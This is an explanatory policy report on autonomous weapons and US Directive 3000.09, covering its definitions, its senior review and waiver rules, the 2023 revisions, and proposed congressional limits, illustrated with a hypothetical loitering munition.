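# Autonomous weapons with little human oversight, and the checks that restrain governments from building them

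## What autonomous weapons are and who can restrain a government that builds them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. Warships have carried guns of this kind since 1980, as a last defence against incoming missiles. Armed forces are now extending the idea to drones that search the ground for vehicles. One reason, evident in the war between Russia and Ukraine, is that jamming cuts the radio link between remotely piloted drones and their pilots. The United States adopted the first national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012. No treaty deals specifically with them, although states have discussed them in Geneva for more than ten years.

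Supporters expect such weapons to react faster than people can and to keep working when communications fail. Critics expect software to mistake civilians for fighters, and they doubt that anyone will be held responsible. Some also fear that a government that can fight with few soldiers will meet less resistance at home. Much of the argument is therefore about who can check a government by stopping such a weapon or setting conditions on it, and at what point.

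### Definitions

States have never agreed on a definition, and the American one has filled the gap in much of the international debate, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It stands in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised the text of 2012. (The Trump administration now calls the department the Department of War. In June 2026 it ordered a further update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).)

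Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack. A missile that steers itself around air defences towards a building is not autonomous in this sense if an officer chose the building.

An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon system is designed to let its operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. It is still autonomous because it can fire without anyone's approval.

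A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only the targets that an operator has selected. Its software may also handle tasks such as finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, timing the shot and homing in on the target. The operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group.

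The Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them, so the same hardware can count as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms maker Anduril. The Altius can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as a drone that an operator merely supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Taking the drone apart would not show an outsider which description was true in the field.

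A *decision-support system*, unlike all of these, is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who formally decides, and it does not fire weapons itself. The attack may come from a piloted aircraft with an ordinary bomb. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it appears not to cover this software, however heavily a commander relies on its recommendations. Just Security doubts that definitions built around the weapon itself can cover the steps before and after aiming, which AI has already automated or advised on in the war in Iran.

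### One munition under three kinds of control

Soldiers, diplomats and journalists often describe human supervision in terms of a loop. A person *in the loop* approves each attack. A person *on the loop* watches and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, they neither approve attacks nor watch and intervene once the weapon is active. In Just Security's scheme, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category, and "on the loop" roughly matches its operator-supervised one.

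A loitering munition shows the difference. This is an armed drone that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose an army sends one to destroy armoured vehicles inside a square 10 km on each side. The drone has a camera and software that recognises armoured vehicles, and it can stay up for forty minutes. The airframe, warhead and software are the same in every case below.

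With a human *in the loop*, the commander approves the mission and the software marks possible vehicles on the operator's screen. The operator judges whether each is an enemy vehicle and whether attacking it would be lawful, then selects it or moves on. The munition dives only after the operator selects a target, and it can finish the dive alone if the link drops. If the link drops before the operator has selected a target, there should be no attack. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not pick new targets when communications are lost.

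When a person is *on the loop*, the software selects a vehicle and begins the attack without waiting for approval. The operator can see what is happening and has until the last seconds before impact to stop it, but if the operator is distracted or unsure, the attack goes ahead. If the enemy jams the communications link, nobody can supervise the attack, and it continues unless the designers made the munition abandon it when contact fails.

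When humans are *out of the loop*, they make all their decisions before launch. The commander sets the search area, the flying time and the type of target, based on what the army knows about civilians and friendly troops in the area. The software then chooses which vehicle to strike and when. Nobody sees the target image, and nobody can react if a column of refugees enters the area 30 minutes into the flight.

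American policy requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or obtain new instructions. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field such weapons without limits on time and area (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

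The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons blurs when the order names a group. Suppose that scouts have seen a column of tanks in the box and the commander orders an attack on that column. The column is a specific target group, so the weapon counts as semi-autonomous although nobody picks out an individual tank. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the attack looks very much like one under the order "any armoured vehicle in the box", which would make the weapon autonomous.

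Writers also use the loop terms inconsistently. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) applies "on the loop" to a self-aiming rifle whose target a human selects, but the Pentagon would call that rifle semi-autonomous. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, suggests dropping the terms. In War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* he objects that they imply continuous supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack. A person who fires a homing missile, for example, often cannot call it back. His point is fair, but the terms do indicate whether anyone looks at the target before the weapon strikes it, which a general reference to human judgment leaves out.

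### What machine learning adds

Horowitz's main example of an existing autonomous weapon is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended American warships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more missiles approach than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode. Scharre notes that the Aegis system on warships and the Patriot air-defence system on land also have modes with different degrees of autonomy.

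Autonomous weapons built for attack also have a precedent in the Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s. It can circle over a region for up to nine hours, comparing the radio emissions it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives into the source of a match. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published in 2022 by the Washington research institute CSIS, Gregory Allen describes the Harpy and stresses that such a weapon needs no machine learning. Ordinary software is enough when the target emits a distinctive signal, and few civilian objects resemble a military radar or a missile closing on a ship.

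A parked tank sends out no such signal. To find it, software has to recognise a shape in a camera image, perhaps under netting or half behind a barn. Machine learning makes this possible. Developers give a program many labelled images, and the program adjusts itself until it can classify new ones. This extends the possible targets from radars and missiles to nearly anything a camera can see. In February 2025 Russia deployed a loitering munition, the V2U, which according to Ukrainian intelligence can find, select and attack targets in this way without an operator.

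Engineers can read a list of radar frequencies line by line, but they often cannot explain why a neural network identified one object as a tank and another as a lorry. The network's performance can fall when the surroundings differ from the training images, so developers must retrain the software, and each retraining alters a weapon that officials have already approved. The 2023 directive requires a new senior review when the algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those in the original approval, so someone must judge whether a change is substantial.

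It can be hard to establish afterwards what a weapon did. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described forces in Libya using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

### The law of armed conflict and the weapons review

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its rules bear most directly on them:

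- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only against the former.
- **Proportionality.** They must not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** They must take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

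Recognising a tank helps with distinction but does little for proportionality, because the value of destroying a given tank depends on the course of the battle, and the harm depends on who is near it. An operator in the loop can weigh these things for each vehicle. If nobody is in the loop, the commander has to weigh them beforehand for the whole target area and cannot call off the attack later. That may be quite feasible in an empty desert, but it is much harder to defend around a town.

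States also have to review new weapons before using them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Horowitz notes that a weapon nobody could use lawfully would fail such a review whether or not it was autonomous.

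This weapons review covers only the weapon's expected uses and leaves the judgment of each later attack to the commander. The state conducts the review itself and need not publish the result. Autonomy also makes the review harder. When an operator chooses the target, lawyers mainly need to know whether the munition hits it. For the version without an operator, they need evidence of how often the software mistakes other things for armoured vehicles, in terrain like that of the box. Producing such evidence takes time, and the Pentagon has begun to shorten the time available for at least one class of weapon. In a September 2026 memorandum, it asked for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

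### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many states and campaigners want to go beyond existing law with a standard of *meaningful human control*, under which a person understands, limits and answers for each use of force. Under the American standard, designers should build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase has an agreed meaning. The US Mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the United States had deliberately left its wording vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment.

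The two standards can still give different answers about the loitering munition. If nobody is in the loop but the commander has good reason to think that the box holds an armoured brigade and no civilians, the commander has made an informed decision before launch, which could satisfy the American standard. Horowitz makes this argument about a future air-to-air missile that finds its target by computer vision and that nobody can recall, since a commander authorised the force, an operator fired, and only the seeker is more capable than before. Under meaningful human control, the answer depends on what counts as one "use of force". If it is the launch, tight limits on time, area and target may be enough, but if it is each strike, somebody has to know what the munition is about to hit. The difference is greater for a swarm of a hundred munitions, where one launch decision leads to a hundred strikes.

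Each word contributes to this difference. A person can finish exercising "judgment" before the weapon is launched, while "control" suggests continued influence over it afterward. "Appropriate" lets the department that wants the weapon decide how much judgment is required.

Loose wording has already misled officers. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required him to keep a human in the decision. Allen replied that no such rule existed. Mistaken belief in a ban could keep officers from building lawful defensive weapons and lead voters to see no need for a law. A bill before Congress in 2026 is also loosely worded. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it refers to human judgment without detailing what that would look like. If Congress passes the bill without defining the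 phrase, the Pentagon will largely decide what the law requires.

### Who can stop or shape such a weapon

A standard restrains a government only if someone can enforce it. The possible checks differ in what they can block and how early they take effect.

| Check | What it can block | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A design that fails the ministry's own tests, policy or legal review | Purchase and fielding; rarely research |
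| Legislature and budget | Money for a programme; a category of weapon or use, by statute | All stages, most easily research and purchase |
| Courts | Government acts that break a statute, a contract or the constitution; they can also punish unlawful attacks | Mostly purchase, and after use |
| Inspectors | Nothing directly; they expose faults and recommend changes | Any stage, usually once a programme exists |
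| Suppliers | Access to their own technology, by refusal or by contract terms | Research and purchase; use, if the contract covers it |
| Treaties | Whatever the parties agree to forbid, for states that join | All stages, depending on the text |
| People who must carry out orders | A particular deployment or attack, by refusing, delaying or reporting it | Fielding and use |

Internal reviewers have the best access to information, but outsiders can see little of their work. A Pentagon spokesperson told reporters the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The extra approval by senior officials under Directive 3000.09 also comes late. Horowitz points out that the directive does not regulate research, experiments or prototypes, so a weapon may have a working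 prototype and supporters in the military before those officials see it.

Legislatures can act as early as the research stage, because research needs funding. They also have powers over military organisation and appointments. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president may create the command under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation.

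Auditors give a legislature facts that it could hardly get otherwise. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of them said their project's requirements did not match the department's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office teaching those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The auditors could only recommend that the Pentagon fix these problems, and 10 projects are too few to represent the rest.

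A supplier's refusal restrains a government only while the government needs that supplier and cannot easily punish it. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the Pentagon's response unprecedented and coercive. The dispute went to court, where a company can contest how the government treats it, but American judges seldom rule on which weapons the military may have. In June 2026 a White House memorandum required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use, as Nguyen and Horowitz report in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

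A treaty could bind several governments at once, but the Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. One objector can therefore block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. In November 2026 the parties gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

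Even when every other check has failed, a government still needs people to carry out its orders, and they can refuse. How many people can refuse depends on the weapon. With a human in the loop, the loitering munition's operator can decline to select a vehicle. With a human on the loop, the operator can still break off the dive. With humans out of the loop, only the commander who sets the search area and the crew who launch the munition can refuse, and they must do so before anyone knows what it will hit.

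## The case for review inside the defence department

American officials rely mainly on the defence department's own review, the check closest to the weapon. They argue that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, and that specialists who examine each design can stop the dangerous ones, while a ban would also remove useful ones. Directive 3000.09 puts this view into practice. Its text is public, so anyone can read the steps of the procedure and see where an official could stop a weapon.

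### Why officials prefer review to a ban

Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive for 2023, makes the fullest case for internal review in War on the Rocks. He argues that every weapon already has to work as intended and comply with the law. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from top Pentagon officials, but the checklist for this senior review draws on existing rules. If he is right, a ban would add little protection against unlawful weapons and would mainly take away lawful ones.

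The Phalanx gun has protected American ships in the Red Sea from missiles fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. A rule that someone must approve every shot would disable the gun's automatic mode just when the crew needed it.

Reviewers can also judge each weapon on its own evidence. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine proof that an algorithm can accurately attack enemy ships or aircraft than proof that it can accurately attack individual people. Proof would be harder still for software that decides by itself whether a particular person is a combatant. Reviewers could therefore approve an anti-ship missile and reject the software that classifies people. A ban on all autonomous weapons would prohibit both, although a narrower ban on weapons that target people would still allow the missile.

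Officials inside the department can also read classified test results and the plans for using a weapon, which legislators, judges and diplomats mostly cannot. They can demand a design change before a factory starts work. They can also revise their standards as the technology changes, so they do not have to write a single rule that covers every future weapon.

A military need underlies the argument. American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, where a weapon that needs authorisation by radio may be useless. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary who approved the 2023 update to the directive, presented safety as part of the same effort. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon Systems Directive* (Edwards, 2023) quotes her as saying that the update would help the United States lead the world in safety as well as in developing and deploying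 new systems.

### One munition, from prototype to battlefield

The loitering munition that spends up to forty minutes searching a 10 km square for armoured vehicles must meet the design standard in the Department of Defense's 2023 text, whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. It must leave room for the people who command and operate it to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, though the word "appropriate" softens this requirement. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, give feedback on the munition's status and provide a clear way to switch its functions on and off. Designers must protect it against tampering and hacking, and choose technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, which is difficult with a neural network trained on pictures of tanks.

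Next, someone has to decide whether the munition needs the senior review. Four groups of weapons do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode meant for autonomous attack;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
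- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of electronic jamming.

With a human in the loop, the munition belongs to the first group and does not need the senior review. But if the Army also wants a setting in which the munition chooses which vehicles to attack, the whole weapon needs the review, even if crews normally keep a person in the loop. With a human on the loop, it needs the review because it hunts vehicles rather than defending a base or a ship. With humans out of the loop, it always needs the review because nobody supervises it and it carries a warhead.

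The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is harder to limit. The Army could, for example, mount the munition on a robotic supply truck and let it attack any tank that threatens the truck while a distant operator watches. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that almost any weapon could count as "defending" a drone that operates in enemy territory. He imagined an armed robot dog that wanders near a tank formation and may open fire without senior approval, as long as it does not target humans. An attack on the tanks could still kill their crews.

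Programme staff must document any claim that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this 2023 addition as a box to tick that forces staff to consider whether the weapon needs review. A working group will advise a service on that question, but only if the service asks. The service that wants the weapon therefore seems to make the first judgment about whether senior officials will review it.

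The Army can build prototypes and fly them on a test range without the senior reviewers' approval until formal development begins. That happens at the Pentagon's Milestone B for a major programme and after a preliminary design review for a smaller one. At that point three officials must approve the munition, and three must approve it again before fielding, so a single refusal is enough to stop it.

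| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can, with the actual controls, tactics and training |
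| Failure and tampering | The design reduces the likelihood and consequences of both | The safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | The tests have assessed performance, and engineers have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | The full legal review is complete |

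Two further questions appear only on the first checklist. One is whether the design keeps to the commander's limits on time and area. A munition that has lost contact cannot receive new instructions when it reaches those limits, so the designers must build in a way for it to end the attack. The other is whether the design and the plan for its use account for risks to things that are not targets, such as a bus on the road through the square. The directive calls for both reviews when the department develops and then fields a weapon. A drone that the Army bought ready-made might go straight to the second checklist, which omits both questions, although the general rule about time and area would still apply.

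### What the tests have to show

The testing duties apply even to weapons exempt from the senior review. Testers must try the munition in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which for this weapon would mean decoys, camouflage and jamming. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. When developers change the software after the first operational tests, further tests must show that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature.

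The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it gives no figure and doesn't require proof that the munition never errs. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

A single threshold would be hard to set, because the same software is safer in some places than in others. Suppose a munition's software mistakes one civilian lorry in 500 for an armoured vehicle. Over a desert where it scans two lorries per flight, it would make that mistake about once in 250 flights. Near a town where it scans a hundred per flight, it would do so about once in five. This is a good argument for review by specialists, who can approve the munition for the desert only. But the approval protects civilians only as long as commanders keep to its conditions.

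Under the directive, commanders must use the munition in line with its testing and approval, and they may not change how it operates in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. If the enemy jams its radios, a brigade that has only the approved in-the-loop version may not switch on automatic targeting until someone in Washington approves it.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the three under secretaries or the vice chairman. The waiver removes the two approvals and their checklists, but the design standard, the testing duties and the services' duty to conduct legal reviews remain in force because they appear elsewhere in the directive. The under secretary for research and engineering would still have to evaluate the tests done during the munition's development, but the munition could be used in war without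 the approval of the three senior officials.

### Three common errors about the directive

The directive does not ban any autonomous weapons, though people often assume it does. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", which includes weapons that select people as targets. The nearest thing to a prohibition is the limit on time and area, which rules out a munition that roams indefinitely.

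The directive also does not require a human in the loop, although many believe it does. The phrase does not appear in the document, and Horowitz says the drafters left it out on purpose. The Pentagon's own statements help to reinforce the belief. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may well describe current practice, but the department could change the practice without changing the directive.

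The third mistake concerns how the directive treats research and prototypes. Horowitz is right that such work needs no senior approval. In early 2023 even the most advanced programmes, including the Air Force's planned robotic wingmen, were still at that stage, according to Breaking Defense. But his correction goes slightly too far, because the directive's general standards apply to the design, development and testing of weapons, before senior review. The directive also counts a prototype as fielded once the military puts it into operational use. If the Army sent fifty experimental munitions to a war, it would need the second approval or a waiver, even if it still called them experimental.

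### What changed in 2023

Horowitz called the revision "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed its timing to a Pentagon rule that requires officials to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article on a Pentagon website, Garamone (2023) also reported that the core had not changed. The definition of an autonomous weapon, the phrase about human judgment and the two rounds of approval did stay the same, but several of the smaller changes matter.

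Some of the changes tightened the rules. The 2012 text limited only how long an attack could last, while the new one also limits its area. It makes clear that weapons with an autonomous mode need the review, as do approved weapons that have been substantially modified. Reviewers must consider risks to non-targets. The department also added its ethical principles for AI, which require that people can switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Scharre regards the new definition of a "specific target group" as the most significant clarification, because it shows what still counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. Under that definition, a munition ordered to attack any tank of a certain model is clearly autonomous.

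Other changes loosened the rules. The Department of Defense's 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the current text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons covered only a weapon at the base or on the ship it protected, where people could shut it down by hand. The weapon can now be elsewhere and connected through a network. Breaking Defense points out that such a weapon may still fire when the network fails and nobody is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but it could also kill people if the weapon fires in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

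The waiver also became easier to obtain. The 2012 text listed the approving officials with an "and", which suggested that they had to request a waiver together, but the new text uses "or". Under the 2012 text, no waiver could cover the legal review. The new waiver clause omits that rule, so the protection now depends on the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews.

The 2023 text drops the old rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets when they lose contact. This deletion is probably less serious than it looks, because a munition meant to choose a new target after losing contact would be working as an autonomous weapon and so would need the senior review. But the change does remove an outright ban that any engineer could understand.

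The revision made approval easier to seek. The old directive described a review without explaining how to start one, and Scharre told Breaking Defense that programme managers did not know whom to approach. The new text gives them an office to write to, a flow chart and a working group. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the working group is meant to help senior leaders consider the full range of the department's interests. All its members are government employees or serving members of the armed forces.

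### Waivers, undefined terms and secrecy

Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. It wants a ban on weapons that operate without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both kinds if the reviewers approve, and a waiver for "urgent military need" can remove even that requirement. The directive does not define the phrase, set an end date for a waiver or require anyone to announce it.

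A defender of the waiver can answer that armies need a way to act quickly in a war, and that testing and legal review still apply under it. The directive's text supports this answer, but the answer is less reassuring in practice. Although offices outside the service would still evaluate tests, the directive does not say that a poor evaluation stops the weapon, whereas a single refusal in the senior review does.

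Human Rights Watch also objects that nobody has explained what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. The complaint about the missing explanation is fair, but the directive partly settles who decides. For weapons that go to senior review, the approving officials must verify that the design allows an appropriate level of judgment. For exempt weapons, the military departments largely decide for themselves.

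The group was also troubled that the drafters had removed several references to "control", a word that American diplomats have repeatedly resisted in international talks. A Pentagon official replied that one of the deletions was for technical accuracy, because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. The drafters also changed the definition of an "unintended engagement" from force that damaged an unintended target to force used against one. Human Rights Watch feared that harm to bystanders would no longer count, but the official said the aim was to broaden the definition. The new text still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so this fear seems overstated.

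The directive's limited scope is a more serious problem. It binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has operated armed drones, or the police and border forces. It also excludes mines and cyber weapons, though Horowitz said other policies already governed cyber weapons.

The hardest objection to answer is that if expert review catches unsafe weapons, there should be an example of one it has caught. In 2019, more than six years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The Congressional Research Service knew of none that had gone through it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. By 2023 officials would no longer discuss individual weapons.

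This record does not show that the review fails. Few programmes may have come far enough to need it, and a service may drop a doubtful design because it expects a refusal. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that American forces had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that they had not. The public has no example of a rejected weapon, a required redesign or a completed review, so supporters are asking outsiders to trust a process whose results they cannot see. The department could answer much of this criticism by publishing the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year, which would not reveal any designs.

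### A rule that the executive can rewrite

The directive is an internal order. A deputy secretary approved each version, and the department can replace it without a vote in Congress. The officials who apply it serve under the secretary, who may want the weapon quickly. Critics conclude that the directive will restrain a government only as long as that government chooses to follow it.

The best reply is the directive's history. The Obama administration issued it, the first Trump administration made only administrative changes in 2017, and the Biden administration kept its main elements. A rule that survives two changes of party gains some force because officers train under it and programme managers plan for it. Revisions have also tightened the directive as well as loosened it, as the limits on area show.

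This reply was tested in April 2026, when the Pentagon approved, without public disclosure, a new version of its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, the document describes a shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor, and says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and contains new material on reducing civilian harm, so it is not simply permission to use such systems. A spokesperson said the document resulted from several years of work. But it is official guidance on the use of force, and the most recent public edition dates from 2018.

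The state of the department's internal watchdogs is even more directly relevant, because the directive relies on them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for realistic trials, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides which data the services must collect once a weapon is in use. The office now faces a proposed cut of two-thirds, which would force it to examine fewer weapons or spend less time on each, at a time when the department wants many more weapons.

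Lawyers are the other safeguard meant to remain in place after a waiver, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has dismissed senior military lawyers. The legal rules haven't changed, but the dismissals give the lawyers' successors a reason to hesitate before telling a commander or programme manager that a weapon is unlawful. The inspector general, who issued findings in May 2026 on the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm, can recommend changes but cannot order them.

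All of this weakens the argument from history, which relies on the directive's text having survived, though it doesn't prove that an official has approved an unsafe weapon. The text could stay unchanged while the people who enforce it become fewer or more cautious, and outsiders would struggle to notice because the reviews are secret. Some senators want to write the senior review into law, which would protect the procedure but would not by itself provide testers or independent lawyers.

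Directive 3000.09 is also under revision. President Trump signed the White House memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, 2026, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the memorandum supports constitutional rights in words only. The president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Annual review could keep the rules in step with the technology, but it would also give every administration a yearly opportunity to relax them.

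The memorandum does not specify whether the update should loosen or tighten the directive. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth has since pursued this goal for counter-drone weapons. Yet the memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and says that military AI must be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If officials applied this requirement to each weapon, it would be stricter than the present directive and hard to meet for a munition that nobody can contact after launch. They could instead apply it to the weapons programme as a whole, in which case correcting the software between flights might be enough.

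The 90 days ended on September 3. By early December 2026 the Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive, which left the 2023 text in force. The memorandum provides for a classified annex, so the public may not see all of the new policy.

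## The case for limits set by the legislature

Because the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons, several Democratic senators want the main limits in a statute, which the department could not change by itself. In June 2026 the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee largely agreed and put rules into a draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. The committee had never before tried to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons in this way, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

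### What the Pentagon must already tell Congress

So far, Congress has required the department to report on autonomous weapons but has let it set the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists a reporting requirement from each of three successive National Defense Authorization Acts.

| Law | What the secretary of defense must send to Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
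| NDAA for fiscal 2024, section 251 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description and the reasons | Within 30 days |
| NDAA for fiscal 2025, section 1066 | A comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2026, section 1061 | Notice of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 | Within 30 days of the waiver |

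The newest duty fills a gap in the directive, which does not require anyone to announce a waiver. Under the U.S. Code (2025), the notice must explain why the department issued the waiver, describe the weapon and give the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, although the secretary may add a classified annex, so members of Congress should be able to discuss at least part of it openly.

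Suppose the Army urgently wants, in wartime, the loitering munition that searches a 10 km square with no human in the loop, and the deputy secretary waives the senior review. Congress might not learn of the waiver for 30 days. Each munition flies for at most 40 minutes, so the Army could have launched hundreds by then. Members could hold a hearing or cut funds, but being notified would not give them the power to stop the launches.

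If the Army classed the munition as semi-autonomous, or as a defence for its robotic supply trucks, it would not need a senior review, so there would be no waiver and no notice of one. The yearly report is more useful because it covers approvals and deployments in general. It is also the closest thing to the record of completed reviews that outsiders have asked for, but it goes to the defence committees. In March 2026, more than a year after Congress first required the report, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

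### Why senators want a statute

The best argument for a statute is that an administration can't loosen it alone. It can loosen a directive with one signature, and to reverse that, Congress has to pass a law, with two-thirds of each chamber if the president vetoes it. To remove a limit set by statute, an administration needs a majority in both chambers, so the limit's supporters can block the change with a majority in either one.

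Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, complained at a hearing on the Pentagon's 2027 budget that policy was lagging behind funding for autonomous weapons. According to Military Times, she said the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and expected it to change more often than in the past.

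Michael clearly meant that the department would write the new policy, and Ernst did not say that Congress should. But Michael's answer weakens the main defence of the directive, that its core has survived several administrations. Officers and engineers cannot rely on the directive in the same way if the department expects to keep rewriting it.

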